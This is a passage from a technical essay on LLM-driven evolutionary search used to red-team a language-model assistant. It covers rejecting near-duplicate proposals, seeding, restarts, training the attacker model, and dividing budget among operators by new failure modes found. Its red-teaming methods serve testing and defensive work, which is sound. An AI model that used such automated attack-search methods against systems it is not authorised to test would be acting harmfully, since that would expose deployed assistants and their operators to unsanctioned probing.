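Another remedy leaves the model unchanged and discards proposals that closely resemble stored ones. If the software rejects a share D of all proposals, the chance that a given test evaluates a particular remaining candidate rises from q to q/(1 − D), but the chance that a given model call proposes that candidate stays at q.

Suppose 80% of the library proposer's questions are near-copies of earlier ones. Rejecting those before testing means a date with a slash turns up once in 10,000 tests instead of once in 50,000, but the proposer still has to write 50,000 questions to produce it. Rejecting near-copies is therefore worthwhile when testing a question takes more time or compute than writing one, as it may in red-teaming with a large target model and a careful judge.

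*ShinkaEvolve* rejects a program if the similarity between its embedding and that of a stored program is above 0.95. This gave much better results than no rejection. Also having a language model judge novelty added little improvement.

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) tested the same idea more widely and found no consistent benefit. It ran 12 simple searches on five tasks, with similarity limits of 0.95 and 0.8, with and without a judge model. Rejecting overly similar candidates generally increased variety, but the best scores mostly stayed the same or got worse. On a task to find a short route through 100 cities, the average length of the best route rose from 1,719 to about 1,775.

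The studies measured search effort differently, which can explain part of the disagreement. Sakarvadia and colleagues gave every search the same number of tokens, so each rejected program left fewer tokens for the rest of the search. They point out that earlier work, including ShinkaEvolve, counted only the programs tested, which leaves out the tokens used to generate rejected ones. They also used rejection to keep near-copies out of the pool of parents, but near-copies of a very good program in the pool may be the parents that a search for one best answer needs.

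For red-teaming, the similarity measure is a bigger worry. "Are you open on 3 April?" and "Are you open on 3/4?" mean the same thing, and their embeddings may well be more than 0.95 similar. A filter that compares meanings would then discard the question the search was meant to find. Comparing the questions' form as well, for instance by always keeping the first example of a new date format, would avoid this.

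*VendiEvolve* uses a diversity measure to help choose which stored programs go into the model's next prompt. This changes the context and therefore the distribution of programs the model proposes. The method improved the final results on circle packing.

### Starting points and restarts

The starting candidates determine which proposal distributions a search begins with, and good candidates can replace a lot of searching. If one in 20 real visitor questions contains a date with a slash, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one, while the proposer would have to generate about 150,000 questions for the same chance. If the library is allowed to use its visitors' questions, seeding the search with a few hundred of them is probably the best way to find faults that ordinary users run into.

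When no such collection exists, the model can produce its own starting points. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that candidates became less varied as a search kept revising its earlier results. Separate rewrites of the original program stayed more varied because no earlier answer influenced the next one. They therefore used the first part of the budget for separate rewrites, stopped when the best score leveled off, and started an ordinary search from the best candidates.

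They tried this with three established systems, ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and optimize_anything, giving each the single best program from the first stage. Final scores rose by 2 to 21% with no increase in the total budget. This result is better evidence for strong starting points than for varied ones. When they made the starting population of their simple searches much more varied, its average quality fell, and so did the final scores.

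*TurboEvolve* sorts programs from earlier runs into clusters of similar code and starts each island with a different cluster. It then replaces some of the weaker programs on each island with strong ones from other clusters. Clustering hardly mattered with the full set of starting programs. Without the best 20% of those programs, the clustered islands improved more steadily than islands with a random assortment and ended with better results.

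Restarting a search that has settled on one approach lets it make its early choices again. *AdaEvolve* does this without discarding anything. When all existing islands stall, it opens a new one with a program chosen at random from its archive. A restart from the same seed with the same model and prompt has the same chance of settling on any given approach as the original run had.

### Training the proposer during the search

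All the remedies so far leave the model's weights unchanged. EvoTune (2025), ThetaEvolve (2025) and TTT-Discover (2026) train the proposer during the search so that high-scoring programs become more probable. Earlier results can then influence new proposals through the weights as well as the prompt, but this requires a model whose weights can be changed and the computing power to train it.

The formula for preference tuning shows how this affects rare candidates. Suppose that, before rescaling, the reward multiplies the old probability of any question that exposes a fault by 50 and leaves all others unchanged. The library's branch questions start with a probability of 1 in 50, and its date questions with 1 in 50,000.

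| | Before training | Trained on both kinds | Trained on branch questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch mix-up | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Date problem | 1 in 50,000 | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 99,000 |

In the middle column, training works very well because the rare questions gain as much as the common ones. But a model can be rewarded only for what it has written, and a training batch of 1,500 questions has about a 3% chance of including a date with a slash. The last column is therefore much more likely. There, the date problem becomes half as probable as before because the branch questions take up more of the total.

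Real training doesn't change each answer separately, so learning to ask about branches could also make related questions more likely. But the available measurements suggest the narrowing is real. In Tava's red-teaming experiment, an attacker trained on its own successes lost more than a third of the variety in its attacks within 24 updates. Sakarvadia and colleagues cite several studies in which reinforcement learning made models' answers less varied.

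The reward can include variety. Donaghy and Rastogi cite DARLING, a 2025 training method that rewards answers for being both good and different in meaning from the model's other answers. It improved both quality and novelty in creative writing and instruction following, compared with training for quality alone. For red-teaming, the natural equivalent would be to divide the reward for a failure mode among all the attacks in a batch that expose it, as fitness sharing does, so the hundredth branch question would receive almost no reward.

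### Choosing an operator

A designer who has to choose among these options can start with cheap measurements and spend the larger budget on whatever they favor.

Gurkan and colleagues recommend **running neutral chains first** to find instructions that keep a model exploring. Testing three models with four instructions each, in chains of 300 mutations, takes 3,600 calls to the proposers and none to the target or the judge. To compare questions in ordinary language, the designer needs an equivalent of the program skeleton. One option is to replace each name, date and number with a label for its format, so that "3 April" and "7 May" count as the same but "3/4" counts as new. If a chain keeps returning to the same few forms, the instruction may not be keeping the model exploring. Many forms are only a reason to test further, since a model can also produce variety by writing nonsense.

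**The designer should compare the best candidates with a random operator.** Only the operator should differ between the runs. Their budgets should be equal in money or time, not in number of proposals, because a random edit is cheaper and faster than a model's proposal. The random operator should be local or structured, like the program that rewrites dates, because sampling uniformly from all possible strings would be too weak a baseline to be informative. If the random operator finds failure modes that the model misses, the full search should use it for some proposals, even if it finds fewer failure modes in total.

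**A search could divide its budget among operators according to the new failure modes each one still finds.** Existing bandit rules mostly reward score improvements instead. *MadEvolve* (2026), like ShinkaEvolve, rewards a model for how much its programs improve on their parents, and *AdaEvolve* rewards an island for raising its own best score. Such rules would favor an operator that keeps exposing the same fault more and more clearly.

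Suppose the library's search has three operators, and each has written 1,000 questions at the same cost. Each operator gets at least 10% of the next budget. The search divides the remaining 70% among them in proportion to either the number of failures or the number of new failure modes that each operator's questions produced.

| Operator | Failures | New failure modes | Next share, by failures | Next share, by new modes |
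|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 200 | 2 | 50% | 20% |
| Second model | 100 | 3 | 30% | 25% |
| Structured random edits | 50 | 9 | 20% | 55% |

If the budget is divided by how many failures each operator finds, half of it goes to the operator with the least left to find. Dividing it by new modes found instead gives more than half to the random edits, even though 95% of their tests expose nothing.

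The minimum share matters because an operator's yield can recover. Once a random edit has added the first question with a slash to the archive, either model may use it as a parent for questions about loans due on 3/4 or rooms booked for 5/6, and some of those may expose other faults. The search should therefore recount yields regularly and give recent results more weight. With counts as small as two or three, it should also shift the budget gradually, since one lucky question can change the proportions a lot.
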